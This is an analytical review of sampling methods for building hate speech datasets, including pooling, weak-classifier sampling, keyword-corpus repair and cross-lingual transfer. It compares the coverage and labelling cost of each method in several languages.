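Pooling comes from information retrieval, the field that studies search engines. Nobody can judge every document in a large collection, so researchers combine the top results of many search systems and judge only those. Rahman and colleagues did the same with hate speech classifiers. They trained five types of classifier on each of five older corpora and ran the resulting 25 classifiers on a large random sample of tweets. A tweet entered the pool if any of the 25 scored it above a threshold. The team then labelled a random selection from the pool, having found that labelling only the highest-ranked tweets produced less variety.

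About one in seven of the labelled tweets was hateful. To measure coverage, the team divided the number of hateful tweets without a known hate word by the number with one. This gave 14.6%, compared with 10.4% for the corpus by Founta and colleagues. Tweets without a known hate word therefore made up 12.7% of all hateful tweets in the team's corpus and 9.4% in the Founta corpus.

The improvement is small, and the measure depends heavily on the word list and on how a program matches words against it. Yin and Zubiaga, whose list also drew on Hatebase, found no listed word in 46% of the hateful tweets in the Founta corpus. For the same reason, the 12.7% is weak evidence on whether pooling does worse than certainty sampling did in Nigeria, where the list had only 89 words. The team also gives the Waseem and Hovy corpus a coverage of 0%, apparently because it assumed that a keyword search returns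 only tweets with hate words, but Waseem and Hovy searched mainly for topics and hashtags.

Pooling carries over the older corpora's bias towards hate words. Rahman and colleagues used no keyword filter, yet 637 of the 946 tweets in their test set contain a hate word. Most of the older corpora came from keyword searches, so classifiers trained on them tend to give such tweets high scores. The team acknowledges this dependence but points out that a classifier also learns from the other words in hateful posts, so it can find some hate without slurs. BERT, trained on the pooled tweets, still missed most of the hateful test tweets without a hate word. It found only 4 of those 15, compared with 65 of the 119 that had one.

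The team then simulated active learning on the tweets it had already labelled. The simulation started with ten tweets, five of them hateful, and next labelled whichever tweet was most likely to be hateful, repeating this step each time. This found about 80% of the hateful tweets in the pool with half the labelling. Because the pool contained only tweets the team had already labelled, the simulation can't show whether active learning would have found hate that the 25 classifiers missed.

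### A deliberately weak classifier

HASOC is a competition for programs that detect hate speech and offensive content. Mandl, Modha and colleagues wanted its 2020 edition to depend less on hand-picked words (*Overview of the HASOC track at FIRE 2020*, 2020). They took English, Hindi and German tweets from a public archive of May 2019 and trained a simple classifier for each language on older corpora. They deliberately made the English classifier weak, with an F1 of around 0.5. Annotators received every tweet the classifier flagged, plus a random 5% of those it rejected.

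The random 5% of rejected tweets gives this method an advantage over keyword search, certainty sampling and pooling. Each rejected tweet had a 1 in 20 chance of selection, so a researcher can estimate how much hate the classifier missed by multiplying the number of hateful tweets in this sample by 20. The estimate would be rough because the sample would probably contain few hateful tweets. The classifier flagged about 2,600 of 35,000 English tweets, so the sample would hold around 1,620. If 0.3% of those were hateful, annotators would find about five. The description of the data gives no separate count of hateful tweets in the sample.

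The flagged tweets generally yielded little hate speech. In the finished English corpus, 37% of tweets were merely profane and 4% were hateful, while 6% were hateful in German and 8% in Hindi. Two of the older corpora used to train the English classifier label all kinds of offensive language, so a classifier trained on them will pick out swearing, which is far more common than hate.

The best competing program reached a macro-F1 of 0.51 on English when deciding whether a tweet was offensive in any way. About half of the test tweets were offensive, so guessing would score roughly 0.50. Mandl and colleagues conclude that the task is challenging, but most of the offensive tweets contained profanity, which classifiers usually detect easily. Inconsistent labels or a scoring problem seem at least as likely as a hard task to explain the low scores, which are therefore weak evidence about the sampling.

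### Repairing a keyword corpus

For teams that would rather fix an existing keyword corpus than start again, Wiegand and colleagues suggest listing the words most strongly associated with abuse and adding random posts that contain the misleading ones. For the Waseem and Hovy corpus, that would mean adding more tweets about football and commentators, few of which would be sexist.

The amount of extra data depends on how strong the association is. In the corpus by Warner and Hirschberg, almost 80% of the 256 mentions of "Jew" are in abusive posts. Lowering that share to 20% would take about 750 more harmless posts that mention Jews. The new posts would also need labelling, because some will be abusive.

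This repair is practical only for a short list of words, and Wiegand and colleagues warn that the Waseem and Hovy corpus has too many biased words for it to work completely. In the corpus by Kumar and colleagues, even common personal names such as Nahid are associated with abuse, and few people would think to look for those. Adding harmless posts can stop a classifier from flagging football fans, but it won't help the classifier recognise kinds of hate that the search missed.

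Limiting the number of posts per author addresses a different bias. Arango, Pérez and Poblete found in *Hate Speech Detection is Not as Easy as You May Think* that two users had written 65% of the hateful tweets still available from the Waseem and Hovy corpus. They re-examined two classifiers with published F1 scores of 93% or more. After they corrected errors in the original tests, the scores fell below 80%. When the test tweets came from users who weren't in the training data, macro-F1 fell below 44%.

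Arango and colleagues then limited the number of tweets per user and added tweets from the 2017 corpus by Davidson and colleagues. The classifiers did better on other data, but much of the improvement may have come from the added tweets, since both changes were made together.

A limit on posts per author works best during collection, when posts by other people can replace those it excludes. Applying it afterwards can remove most of a category. A single account wrote nearly all the racist tweets that Wiegand and colleagues analysed, so a limit of 100 per author would leave fewer than 120. A later limit may also be impossible, because many published corpora omit user identities. When Arango and colleagues asked another team for them, the team refused, citing privacy and arguing that detection should focus on language. Starting from a large random sample largely prevents a few authors from dominating.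 In the pooled corpus, only seven of the 9,534 users wrote more than two tweets.

Checking for bias after each search round is cheaper than repairing a finished corpus. Ousidhoum and colleagues proposed their B1 and B2 scores for this, but a list of the words and authors most associated with each label would be easier to act on. For example, after labelling a few hundred posts, a team might see that most of its sexist tweets mention football and change the search before paying to label thousands more. Each round would also need some posts that match none of the search words, because the check can't detect hate that no query has returned. Neither Ousidhoum and colleagues nor Wiegand and colleagues tested whether such checks lead to better classifiers.

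### Borrowing labels from other languages

A team might avoid a new search by training on labelled posts in another language. Bokaei, Magdy and Webber tested this in 14 languages in *When Does Hate Transfer?* (2026). They trained a separate copy of a language model on existing data in each language and tested every copy on all 14. The table shows macro-F1 for Gemma 4, the newest of their three models. The last row is for a general-purpose version of the model without hate speech training.

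| Trained on | Tested on English | Tested on French | Tested on Arabic |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 97 | 81 | 60 |
| French | 83 | 95 | 47 |
| Arabic | 57 | 47 | 93 |
| No hate speech data | 87 | 78 | 67 |

About half of the test posts are hateful, so guessing would score around 50. English and French data transfer fairly well to each other, but neither is much use for Arabic. Transfer looks even weaker when compared with the untrained model in the last row. Training on English posts gave a French score only 3 points higher and an Arabic score 7 points lower. The comparison is slightly uneven because the untrained model had already been tuned to follow instructions, while the others started from a more basic version.

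Arabic did better with data from Urdu (71) and Persian (70). Bokaei and colleagues found that linguistic similarity predicted transfer better than the dates or sizes of the datasets, and suggest that shared culture may also help. Reading individual posts, they found that explicit hate often transferred even between distant languages, but sarcasm and historical references usually didn't. Relying on labels from another language would therefore tend to miss the same kinds of hate that a slur list misses.

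One result suggests that borrowing can work much better. A Llama 3 model trained on Persian, Urdu and Indonesian together, without any Arabic, scored 93 on Arabic, while one trained on Arabic alone scored 91. This is hard to reconcile with the much lower scores for those languages separately, and some of the baselines in that experiment differ from those in the main results, so the experiment needs repeating before anyone relies on it.

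How researchers collected each dataset could also affect transfer. The paper lists the same six labels for its English and French data, and they closely match those of the MLMA corpus, whose creators searched for similar topics in both languages. For Arabic, it names two different sources, including the corpus built by searching for religious groups. A low transfer score between English and Arabic may therefore partly reflect a difference in topics. None of the tests used randomly sampled posts, and the study didn't report separate results for Arabic dialects or code-switched posts.

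### A multilingual collection of YouTube comments

The comments from India, Kenya and Nigeria in Koch and colleagues' dataset allow a cleaner test of transfer, because one team collected them from the same platform and used the same guidelines throughout. The task was to classify comments that mention gender as negative, positive or neutral. A small classifier scored a macro-F1 of 0.70 when trained and tested within each country, but 0.47 when trained on two countries and tested on the third, despite having more training data. Each country had its own annotators, so differences in labelling may explain part of the drop.

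The team chose its keywords with unusual care. It gathered terms from earlier research, used the language model Grok 4 to generate more, and had three reviewers per country check each one's meaning, dialect and everyday use. But only 776 of the 1,530 entries appeared in the comments, and in Kenya only 137 of 366 did. Language models may produce words that people rarely write, and entries in varieties without a standard spelling may not match the spellings used in the comments.

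The team also took no more than 20 comments per keyword. This stops a few common words from dominating the results, as they did in the Davidson corpus.

According to automatic labels, between 30% and 40% of the comments in each country mix languages. The team kept these comments, but they remain harder to classify. GPT-5 nano, a small commercial model, scored 0.87 at detecting mentions of gender in English comments, and between 0.72 and 0.76 in mixed comments and those in other languages.

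Scoring the random comments separately changed one of the conclusions. The small classifier and GPT-5.4 were almost equal at judging how comments treat gender when scored on all the comments (0.67 and 0.64), but the classifier did better on the random comments alone (0.64 and 0.53). A random sample of this size works here because negative comments about gender are common. They made up 2.5% of the random comments in India and 9.2% in Nigeria, far more than the usual share of hate speech on Twitter.

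### Cost, coverage and mixed text

The number of posts that a team has to label to find each hateful one is a better measure of effort than money, because pay varies so much. Labelling the pooled corpus cost Rahman and colleagues about $5,000. Koch and colleagues collected three labels for each of almost as many comments. They report daily rates of about $4 to $14 and 10 to 12 hours of work per annotator, which comes to roughly $100 in total if a working day is eight hours.

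| Method | Labelled posts per hateful post | Hate that it can't reach |
|---|---|---|
| Random sample (Nigeria) | 625 | None |
| Keyword search (Nigeria) | 3 | Posts without a listed word or group name |
| Certainty sampling (Nigeria) | 4 | Posts that never rank in the top 10% |
| Pooling (English) | 7 | Posts that all 25 classifiers score below the threshold |
| Weak classifier plus 5% (English, German, Hindi) | 12 to 25 | None, but it skips 95% of rejected posts |

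Only the three Nigerian figures are directly comparable, because the other teams used different definitions and sources. In Nigeria, certainty sampling needed only about one more label per hateful tweet found than the keyword search did, and it found far more hateful tweets that contained none of the listed words. But it required a collection of 100 million tweets and enough computing power to score them 25 times.

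The Nigerian study is also encouraging for mixed text. Annotators checked the language of 500 tweets from the keyword and certainty samples and 500 from the random one. English mixed with Pidgin, Yoruba or Hausa made up 17% of the first group. In the random group, the only mix common enough to appear in the figures was English with Pidgin, at 1.5%. The search list covered several languages, the team applied no language filter, and the annotators could read the results. Pairing an English group name with a Yoruba insult, for example, also favours mixed tweets. If the hateful tweets are mixed more often than the harmless ones, a classifier could learn to treat mixing itself as a sign of hate, but the team doesn't break the figures down by label.

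The HASOC method is poorly suited to code-switched text because the organisers selected tweets by Twitter's language label and told annotators not to label content in other languages. Pooling needs several older corpora, and almost none exist for posts that mix French and Arabizi. Active learning can start from a handful of examples, so it is the easiest of these methods to try in Morocco or Algeria, provided the classifier can process Arabizi and the collection includes posts with every language label.

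None of these teams tried certainty sampling on French and Arabic, but it could greatly reduce the number of posts that need labelling. If 0.25% of posts are hateful and a tenth of those mix languages, a random sample would need 240,000 labelled posts to contain 60 hateful mixed ones. At the Nigerian yield of one hateful post in four, certainty sampling would need 2,400, as long as the classifier ranked hateful mixed posts as highly as other hateful posts. A classifier first trained on posts in only one language probably wouldn't, so the starting examples should include mixed posts.
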